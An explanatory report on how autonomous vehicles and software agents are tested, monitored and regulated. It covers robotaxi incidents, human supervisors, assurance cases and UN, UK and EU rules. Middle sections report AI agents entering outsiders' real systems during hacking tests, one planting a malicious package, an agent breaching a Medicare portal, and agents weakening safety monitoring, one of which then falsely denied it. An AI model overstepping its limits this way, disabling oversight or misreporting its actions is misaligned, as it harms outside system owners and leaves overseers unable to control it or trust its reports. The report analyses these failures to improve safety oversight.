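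The car detected the collision immediately but misclassified it, so the fourth condition failed. The fifth also failed, because the car pulled over, which is usually sensible after a minor crash but was the worst available response with a person under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month to change how they respond after a collision.

Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff relied on a video to show what had happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. The review found no intent to deceive. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It maintains that it saw only the footage up to the car's first stop.

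The first written reports that Cruise sent to NHTSA also left out the dragging, even though the car's sensors and logs had recorded the whole event. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It later admitted that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) gives Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before contact. Prompt notice let NHTSA and the NTSB start their own investigations, so they can check that account.

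### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several developers of software agents found that the isolation of their test computers had failed. This isolation should keep tests from harming outsiders.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which a Claude model broke into real computer systems belonging to outsiders during a test of its hacking ability. The models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious software package in a public repository, where outside programmers could have downloaded it. Anthropic examined the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

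Anthropic put part of the blame on the configuration error and part on the models, which it concluded had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It counts this as misaligned behaviour. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions in these four cases. UK government testers reported a separate incident, which Anthropic's assessment does not cover.

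Other companies had similar failures. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered a real company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. One team's carelessness therefore can't explain the pattern. These tests elicit behaviour that is harmless only in an isolated environment, and mistakes in isolating it do more harm as models become more capable.

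In these incidents, the agents believed, or acted as if they believed, that real systems were part of a test, and did things there that would have been acceptable only in a simulation. This is the opposite of the worry that an agent will recognise a test and behave better in it. Telling an agent in a test that nothing is real can therefore affect what it does. Someone who wanted to misuse an agent could tell it the same thing, so developers need to know how readily it accepts the claim when the evidence points the other way.

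No monitor stopped the agents before they reached outside systems. In terms of the five conditions, this means either no alarm sounded in time or nothing acted on it. The failure criterion may also have contributed, because a program that scores an agent on whether it breaks into its target can count a break-in as progress without checking who owns the computer.

Running many tests makes a leak more likely. If each run had an independent chance of one in 10,000 of reaching the outside world, a campaign of 5,000 runs would have a

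1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 39%

chance of at least one leak. A configuration error is worse than this calculation suggests, because it exposes every run that shares the faulty setting. The developer and its future users benefit from what such a campaign finds, while the owners of the outside systems bear the risk without having agreed to it or, in many cases, knowing about the test. A test of dangerous abilities therefore needs some of the protection that engineers would give a deployed agent, including a monitor that can cut its connection and a check, before the first run, that the seal is closed.

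### How long outsiders wait to hear

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October 2026, most from May or June, according to Fortune. In the case with the clearest public timeline, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

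The agent got in, so any monitor watching it failed either to raise an alarm in time or to trigger a response that stopped it. The next two to four months are harder to judge, because those dates do not show how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and how long it then took to tell the government. The main problem was slow detection if log review found the breach only in late August, or a decision about whom to tell if OpenAI knew in June.

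After an agent breaches a system, the system's owner can limit the harm to people whose records it holds by checking what the agent viewed or copied, closing the weakness and warning anybody affected. The owner can do this only after learning of the breach. A developer may have good reasons to delay a public report, such as keeping others from learning about a weakness they could use. Those reasons apply much less to a private warning to the owner, who is best placed to repair the weakness.

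On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases. ABC News reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this might be a "benign" kind of excessive persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

Whatever the explanation, the fourth condition cannot hold if the agent can switch off the monitor. A learned driving policy chooses a path for the car, so it has no obvious way to rewrite the program that checks the path. But a software agent works with files, settings and commands, which may include the monitor's own settings. Engineers can reduce the danger by running the monitor on a separate system that the agent has no permission to change. The false denial also shows that investigators have to rely on logs the agent cannot edit rather than on the agent's account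 of its actions.

### Independent investigation and self-report

Government investigators can demand records that a company might prefer to keep private. NHTSA asked Waymo for every known school-bus incident, video starting at least 30 seconds before each violation, the car's planned paths, any involvement of remote assistants, and all related tests, including drafts of the results. It also asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident, which would show how many its own monitoring had caught and how many outsiders had reported. A company that does not answer risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

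Koopman expected the NTSB's independent investigation of the Austin cases to take 12 to 24 months to produce a final report, and Waymo can replace its software several times in that period. The NTSB's recommendations are also not binding, and Koopman notes that the NTSB has rated several of NHTSA's past responses to them as unacceptable. The recommendations may be most useful to other companies, which could learn from a failure that Waymo would otherwise have kept private.

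A company can report much sooner than outside investigators and knows more about its system. Outsiders could not easily have worked out that Waymo's new prediction method had triggered an older feature for keeping out of the way of buses. Anthropic could examine how its models had treated signs that their surroundings were real, and it published an unfavourable conclusion. But a company also chooses what its report covers. Waymo's recall report links 12 citations to the fault but does not explain the other Austin passes. It also mentions a successful validation without describing the tests or the pass mark.

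The two kinds of evidence are most useful when they overlap. In Austin, the district's cameras recorded the passes, Waymo's engineers explained one cause, and federal agencies are now checking whether that explanation covers the later cases. Outsiders have less to compare when a software agent fails, because its actions may be recorded only in the developer's logs and in those of an organisation that does not know to check them.

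A count of disclosed incidents is also a poor way to compare developers. A company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds will appear to have more failures than one that does neither. OpenAI's 19 cases can't show that its agents misbehave more than those of a developer that has published none. A regulator or newspaper that drew that conclusion would give companies a reason to monitor their agents less closely.

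Investigations and disclosures cannot show how many failures testing and monitoring prevented, because both begin with a failure that got through. Ten known incidents could remain after a monitor stopped ten others or 10,000. Even a complete answer to NHTSA's question about encounters with stopped school buses would give only the share that went wrong, not how often a separate check stopped the driving software from passing a bus.

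## Studies of the people who supervise autonomous systems

Many monitors can only alert a person to a danger, so a driver, remote operator or software developer has to act on the alarm. These supervisors spend most of their time watching a system that is working properly, and their attention tends to drift, which psychologists call automation complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring people's tendency towards complacency, reports that it affects experts as well as novices and is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment the paper cites, people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

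### Drivers of partly automated cars

A driver supervising an automated car can watch the road and still fail to avoid a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%, 95% interval about 19% to 39%) crashed while looking at the object. Explaining the system's limits beforehand did not prevent these crashes. A later analysis of the 76 drivers found that only those with high trust in the automation had crashed.

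A camera that checks where drivers are looking would have rated all 21 as attentive. The share on real roads could be lower, because people on a test track may assume nobody would put a real danger in front of them. It could also be higher, because owners have months of trouble-free driving to build up trust, while drivers in the experiment had half an hour.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) reports a field study of 29 people who borrowed Volvos for four weeks. The cars had Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead but requires the driver to stay alert. All three groups of drivers ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Some of this difference may come from drivers switching the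 system on when the road is quiet and they are more tempted to look at a phone. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, recruited from people who drive a lot on highways, was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start.

Warnings changed drivers' behavior, though not always as intended. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month, together covering just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. If the steering wheel sensor did not detect the driver's hands, the car showed a reminder, then gave louder warnings and finally slowed to a stop. The drivers received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles, and usually responded within three seconds by nudging the wheel.

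Between the first and fourth weeks, escalated warnings fell by 64% per 1,000 miles, while first reminders rose by 26%. Drivers also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away, doing something else or keeping both hands off the wheel. They had learned how to satisfy the sensor, so a carmaker that counted only escalated warnings would have wrongly concluded that they were becoming much more attentive. The individual figures are uncertain because there were so few drivers, and one person caused 12 of the 16 cases in which the car locked the driver out of Autopilot.

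### Alarms that are often wrong

About half of the Tesla warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers tend to accept many false alarms because they set thresholds low to avoid missing real dangers. People who hear too many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

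*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports an experiment on finding mines with an automated aid that had two detector settings. One setting missed 22% of the mines and gave false alarms in 12% of the trials without a mine. The other was more sensitive, missing 10% of the mines but giving false alarms in 24% of those trials. It therefore alerts people to 90% of the mines instead of 78%, but this advantage disappears if the extra false alarms reduce the share of alarms people act on by more than about 13% (0.90 × 0.87 ≈ 0.78). This calculation ignores mines that people spot for themselves.

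Experiments differ on how strongly people react to unreliable warnings. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warning sounds whether the system was more or less reliable. Among the earlier simulator studies it cites, some found that drivers complied less with systems prone to false alarms, while others found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. One found that unreliability had a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a real danger.

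These experiments may also understate the problem for systems that rarely fail. Half the trials in the mine study contained a mine, so about 79% or 87% of the alarms were correct, depending on the setting. For a monitor on a well-trained agent, only one in several hundred alarms may be correct, so its users have far more reason to ignore them.

### Remote operators

A remote operator may have to divide attention among several vehicles. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Bogg and Birrell asked 24 people to watch three, five, seven or nine simulated self-driving cars for 15 minutes at a time and hand any stuck car over to another operator. Participants monitored best with five to seven cars. With only three, they often called for help unnecessarily. The paper reports no significant decline in performance during temporary surges to nine cars, but Coventry University's press release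 on the same study, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), describes a considerable drop. This discrepancy gives employers reason to be wary of treating nine cars as a safe workload.

Participants took an average of 13 seconds to respond, according to the university. That may be fast enough for a car that has stopped at a blocked junction, but a car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers about 174 metres in that time. Remote operators who take this long to respond can help a vehicle that is already safe but cannot prevent an imminent collision.

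In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, a further analysis of the experiment, Bogg and Birrell (2026) examined an amber border that appeared around a car's video after the car had been stationary for ten seconds. People intervened more often without the border, both for cars that needed help and for cars that did not. Bogg and Birrell had expected people to miss more problems without it. Dividing the test statistics for these two differences by the square root of the number of participants gives effect sizes of 0.58 and 0.65, where 0.5 counts as large.

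The instructions said that amber meant a stop was probably temporary, so people may have read it as reassurance. This reduced unnecessary interventions but also discouraged useful ones. The order of events is another possible explanation, because each event without the border came last for its car, when participants may have been more tired or impatient.

Text messages from the car had a stronger influence. When the car sent a request for help, participants helped 92% of the time, and when it sent no request, they left it alone 94% of the time. Such deference works well if the car can reliably detect its own problems, but otherwise the human adds little independent protection. Bogg and Birrell suggest that a car should confirm when all is well and send nothing when its assessment is uncertain, but operators would then need a way to distinguish an uncertain assessment from a broken connection.

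The study provides little evidence about long, quiet shifts. Each car produced a situation that might need help about every ten minutes, so someone watching five cars faced one every two minutes. Operators of a fleet that rarely needs help would have much less to do and would be more likely to become complacent.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and footage from a camera facing the operator.

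| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but does not recognise her as one | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, so an attentive driver would normally see the pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
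| About 1 | Braking still held back | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer |

The operator streamed a video throughout the trip and spent nearly a third of the time looking down. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

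Uber had designed the one-second delay to reduce the effect of false alarms and give the operator time to take over. Its software would brake at up to 0.71 g only if that would prevent the collision, not to make the impact less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking because their radar might interfere with Uber's sensors. Volvo's simulations suggested that those systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and Uber seldom checked whether operators were paying attention.

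Uber had cameras in the cars, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, after a new display made it easier to record problems. A second operator could have spotted the pedestrian or noticed that the first was watching a video. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and Volvo's automatic braking, stopped delaying its own system's braking, and installed cameras that raised an alert when the operator looked away for several seconds.

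The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes. The investigators called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That may be too generous, because streaming a video is a deliberate breach of the rules, not just a lapse in concentration. But a company that has one person supervise a usually reliable system for hours has good reason to expect some breaches like this.

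### Developers who oversee software agents

Software developers can often check an agent's work before it takes effect, so they have more time than a driver does. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents daily.

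The participants did much of their supervising before the agent started. They agreed a plan with it, divided the work into small tasks and restricted what it could do, for instance by listing files it must never delete. They rarely watched it work, but some became suspicious and stopped it when a run or conversation went on unusually long. One developer found that an agent "doesn't get back on track" after being corrected, and thought it better to rewrite the instructions and start again.

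Most checking came afterwards. Developers compared the old and new code, ran tests and asked for corrections, after which they often had to review everything again because the agent might have changed something else. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts:

- checking the agent's plan and assuming that it followed the plan
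- treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct
- skimming the code, the agent's explanation or a summary of the changes
- trusting the agent in areas the developer does not know well

Checking an agent's plan, running tests and comparing answers from two agents each save time but fail in predictable ways. An agent can depart from its plan, and tests cover only what someone thought to test. If the agent also writes the tests, they may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. One developer felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers, but agents trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

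Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything a fast agent produces. That is a fair reason to check selectively, but it does not show that developers check the right things. The researchers did not measure how many errors got through. They also found participants largely through professional contacts, so the study cannot establish how common each habit is. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, and occasional glances would miss more in a run that lasts for hours.

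### Whether carelessness cancels the benefit

The Volvo and Tesla studies are good evidence that some people pay less attention when a machine does more of the work. A much broader claim, known as risk compensation, is that people respond to better protection by taking more risks. The strongest form of the claim is that the added risk cancels the benefit of the protection, as the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 about compulsory safety equipment in American cars.

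Whether the benefit disappears depends on how much each factor changes:

accidents = dangerous failures by the machine × share that the supervisor misses

A study that measures only driver distraction cannot show whether improving an automated car has increased or reduced accidents. Suppose a car has 100 dangerous failures in a million miles and its driver misses 5% of them, which leads to five accidents. An improved car has only ten failures over the same distance, but its less attentive driver misses 30%, which leads to three accidents, a 40% reduction. If the driver then starts using the system in places where it fails twice as often, accidents rise to six, more than with the original car.

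Evidence from older technology suggests that people becoming less careful does not always cancel out a technology's safety benefits. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported in 2003 that greater seat-belt use in the United States reduced traffic deaths, and they found no significant evidence that belts encouraged careless driving. Automation has also made air travel significantly safer overall, as Elish acknowledges in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), a paper otherwise critical of how operators fare in automated systems. Automatic ground-collision avoidance has saved F-16 pilots who could not respond.

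This evidence doesn't settle the question for partly automated cars, because partial automation depends on the driver's attention and a seat belt does not. The Volvo and Tesla studies did not measure crashes, and IIHS says the safety effect of the Tesla drivers' changed habits is hard to measure. Companies can also take more risks. Uber removed its second operator after a better display made the job easier, which is a clearer case of riskier use than anything in the two driver studies.

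### Who carries the blame

Elish argues that a human supervisor can protect a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for its failure, despite having had limited control over the technology. Elish calls such a supervisor a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. News reports concentrated on the pilots' errors, but Elish argues that the alarms, the controls and years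 of relying on automation had made those errors more likely.

Elish also applies the idea to the Tempe crash, where the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors said in March 2019 that the company was not criminally liable (Insurance Journal, 2019). The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) proposes asking whether a person could realistically have acted differently and understood the situation well enough. The Tempe operator had been trained, knew how the system worked and would have had time to respond if she had not been watching a video. She therefore deserved some of the blame, but that does not reduce Uber's responsibility for the disabled braking, the missing second operator and the unwatched recordings. The same questions would lead to a different answer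 for a driver who was looking at the road, had no warning and got control back half a second before impact.

Research on public opinion partly supports Elish. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found that people blame drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes in similar situations. The two results are compatible, because people may judge a machine harshly when it drives alone but blame the human when one was supposed to be supervising it.

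## How regulators and standards use the results, and who is affected

The operator in Tempe was supervising a car that other people had already judged fit for the road. Companies and regulators increasingly base that judgement on an assurance case, which car makers and lawmakers usually call a safety case. It consists of a main claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these streets in dry weather", the smaller claims that together support it, and evidence for each smaller claim.

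Test results support only some of the smaller claims. A long run of random episodes without a collision supports a claim about the crash rate in the simulator. Engineers need paired runs on a track to argue that the simulator resembles the road, and if that argument fails, the collision-free run is no longer evidence about real traffic. They also need a record of a monitor's missed dangers and false alarms to argue that it will prevent some of the remaining crashes. A reviewer can use the crashes that a fuzzer finds to see where engineers looked and what they tried to repair.

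### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, set out AMLAS-RL, a method for building the part of an assurance case that concerns a learned policy. They adapted it from AMLAS, an earlier method for models trained on labelled examples. Their running example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, without hitting an obstacle or lingering in any of eight unsafe zones, and all the positions change at random between missions. The method has six stages:

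1. The team sets safety requirements. The vehicle must reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. The 20-step limit comes from a HAZOP, a structured review of what could go wrong.
2. The team translates these into requirements that engineers can train and test for. Here the policy controls the whole vehicle, so they carry over unchanged.
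3. Instead of collecting a fixed dataset, the team writes plans for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.
4. The developers train one or more policies, rewarding progress towards the goal and penalising collisions and time in unsafe zones. They test the candidates and pass on the best.
5. The verification team runs 500 random missions and 250 that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also uses 5,000 runs to build a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour, from which software calculates the probability of each outcome.
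6. Engineers test the policy inside the complete system and log the sequences of states that lead to errors. A vehicle that had learned to drive everywhere in reverse, for example, might meet all three requirements and still damage its cargo.

After each stage the team writes an argument linking its evidence to its claims. If the vehicle misses a requirement, the team goes back to an earlier stage.

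| Measure | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | 500 random trials | 250 trials near the obstacle | Calculated from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions reaching the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed everything except the trials near the obstacle, where it did not meet the first two requirements. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to stage 3, and the vehicle never reaches stage 6.

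Much of this depends on judgement. AMLAS-RL assumes the requirements from stage 1 are correct, so no later result can reveal that allowing a 10% collision rate was too lenient. The second requirement limits time in unsafe zones, but the tests compare only the average with that limit. If the vehicle spent 5 steps in unsafe zones in three-quarters of its missions and 49 in the rest, the average would be 16 and it would pass, even though it far exceeded the limit in a quarter of its missions.

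Whether the vehicle passes near the obstacle also depends on how regulators choose to apply the requirements. If the random trials represent real use, they already include difficult starts in the right proportion, and the vehicle meets the requirements overall. Requiring the same figures from its hardest starts is stricter, and sensible if those starts could become common. The evidence that it reaches the goal less often near the obstacle is weak. With 250 trials, the 95% interval around 57.6% runs from about 51% to 64%, so the vehicle may do as well there as elsewhere.

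A reviewer also has to check the formulas. As printed, the example's reward subtracts a negative penalty, which would give the vehicle 10 points for a collision. Two of the conditions for the model calculation swap the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal", so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. These errors are probably in the paper and not in the software, because the vehicle did learn to reach the goal. In a real assurance case, the same errors could lead to a formal proof of the wrong property.

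UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, covers a whole autonomous vehicle, whereas AMLAS-RL covers one learned component. UL 4600 lists hazards and topics that a safety case has to address, calls for an independent assessment, and asks companies to track whether their claims still hold once vehicles are in use. Like AMLAS-RL, it lets the developer set the numerical safety targets, so a developer could satisfy either one with a careful argument for a weak target unless a reviewer objects.

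### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves without supervision. One version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other, a matching global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly acts afterwards.

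Neither version is yet binding on car makers. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object to Regulation 185. It can take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027, and only if no more than a fifth of the countries object. For the other version, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is supposed to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, or explain in writing why it can't.

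As Gardner explains in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (2026), an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. Makers have to show this with a combination of simulation, controlled tests and real-world data. They must also show that the simulators and other test methods are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. In the view of Japan's representative, the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring after release than on pass-or-fail tests, as recorded in the UN session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

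The makers therefore run most of the tests, and authorities mainly check the makers' work. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, notes in its detailed comments on the draft that each country could choose whether to run its own confirmatory tests. Makers would report critical events and longer-term trends to the authorities. "Authorized entities", a term the draft left undefined, would have access to data recorded in the vehicle.

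Where regulators must approve a vehicle before it is sold, a poor safety case should keep it off the market, but according to the Alliance, the draft had no timetable for decisions and no appeals process. In the United States, a regulator may never see a poor test result unless it investigates vehicles already on the road.

The Alliance and Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, object that there is no agreed way to measure a system against a competent and careful driver. The Alliance would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk until researchers develop measurable tests for specific scenarios. Consumer Reports wants the regulator to define how to measure equivalence, and wants somebody independent to assess each safety case so that they do not become "unreviewed self-attestations".

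The draft included an independent review but did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow reviewers from a separate part of the same company, because outsiders would need access to trade secrets and qualified ones may be scarce. Both concerns are reasonable, but a company's own staff are more likely to share the developers' assumptions, and they depend on the same employer for their jobs.

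The draft also required that a system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance objects that no driving system can guarantee this when sensors get blocked and other road users behave unpredictably. The Alliance is right that no finite set of tests could show that a system meets this requirement. The clause may be more useful for assigning responsibility after a crash than for deciding whether to release a system.

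Regulators are still working out how the rules apply to systems in which a neural network learns the whole task of turning sensor data into driving. In a recent update listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan reported that governments and companies consider Regulation 185 generally applicable to such systems. They are still discussing how engineers should explain a failure well enough to find its cause and correct it.

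### British and European law

UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) sets a self-driving test for Great Britain. A vehicle passes if it can drive itself "to an acceptably safe standard" and with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Ministers must expand on the safety standard in a statement of safety principles. According to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the aim is for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average-driver benchmark used in most crash comparisons.

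UK ministers cannot authorise any vehicle under the Automated Vehicles Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the Statement of Safety Principles. The government was still consulting on the statement in June 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations. It is also undecided how much testing officials will do themselves, because the UK government's consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles*, leaves the authorisation process to a later consultation.

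The rules on data are clearer. A company will be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. PACTS (2024), a British transport safety organisation, notes that these companies will have to share incident data and miles driven, so regulators will have the mileage missing from American crash reports. The government must also monitor the vehicles' performance and publish an annual report, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on safety*.

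If a vehicle performs badly in use, regulators can issue compliance notices, order redress or impose fines. The UK Parliament also made it an offence to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with an aggravated offence if someone dies or is seriously injured. This is directly relevant to omissions like the one in Cruise's first crash reports.

The European Union's AI Act has a broader scope but gives makers of driverless cars few direct duties, because separate vehicle law covers them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that the draft regulation's tests concentrated on encounters with other vehicles and did too little to cover pedestrians and cyclists in cities.

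The AI Act's monitoring duties apply to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as a learned controller used as a safety component in electricity or water supply. The provider must plan how it will monitor the system after sale, collect and analyse data on its performance, and report serious incidents to the national authorities. The provider therefore does most of the monitoring and sees most of the data. If the system proves dangerous, the authorities can order the provider to correct it or withdraw it from the market.

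These duties have not started either. An amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports, six days before many of them would have begun. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a Slovenian regulator's guide, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, including safety components of critical infrastructure
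- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by EU product legislation

None of the British, European or UN provisions has therefore been in operation long enough to show whether it prevents harm.

Companies may also struggle to supply the evidence that regulators want after an agent is released. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents that act over many steps. The largest group, 105 papers, dealt mainly with evaluating behaviour, and only 14 dealt mainly with whether evidence stays valid as the agent and its surroundings change. These counts don't measure the quality of the papers, but they suggest that researchers have done little work on methods for keeping an assurance case up to date.

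### Cost and competition

Some argue that automated tools could speed up deployment by making a safety case cheaper, but this effect has not been documented. Even the cost of a safety case is uncertain. The Alliance points out that the preamble to the UN draft acknowledges a lack of quantitative cost data.

Faster, cheaper testing would reduce only part of the cost, because people still have to justify the failure criterion, check the simulator and read the argument. The Alliance claims that no country currently has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft proposes. If that is true, faster tools may produce more evidence than reviewers can examine, and the delay will move from testing to regulatory review.

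Firms with large fleets can collect evidence faster. Waymo's fleet drove about 3.9 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, so it needed under three days to cover the 1.6 million miles in RAND's calculation for reported crashes. A company with 50 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need seven months. Large fleets also record more driving for building simulators and encounter more rare events for checking them.

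This may also reduce competition, though that is less certain. The Alliance argues that compliance costs could fall hardest on small manufacturers and new entrants. It has an interest in lighter rules, but the argument is plausible because an audit or a data system costs much the same for 50 cars as for 5,000. Common international rules could help small companies by sparing them from repeating tests in every country. That would require authorities to accept each other's audits, and the Alliance says the draft left unclear whether they would.

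### When the score becomes the target

A company that has to reach a certain test score may learn to do so without achieving the safety the score is supposed to measure. In 2015, for example, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. No comparable fraud has come to light in the approval of driverless cars, so the risk there remains theoretical.

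It can also happen without any intention to cheat. In the AMLAS-RL example, a vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would have about a 10% chance of reaching 60% in 1,000 trials. If developers tested ten such candidates, the chance that at least one passed would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The developers would then submit the luckiest candidate in good faith. The verification team, running 500 new trials, would reject it about four times in five, which is a strong reason to separate the two teams. But this protection weakens with repetition. Once the verification team has explained why a vehicle failed, the developers know what to train for, so the next attempt needs new hidden tests.

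The UN rules reduce this problem by relying less on fixed tests, but fixed tests apply equally to every company and produce results that outsiders can check. A safety case can cover dangers that no standard test includes, but two competent assessors may disagree about whether it is good enough. Regulators could use both, with a published minimum test and a second set of scenarios that changes with each application.

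### Public confidence and consent

An official approval could give people more confidence than the evidence supports, though it is unknown whether this will happen. After the June vote, the advocacy director of the motoring federation FIA cautioned that the rules are the beginning of an evolving framework, not "the definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

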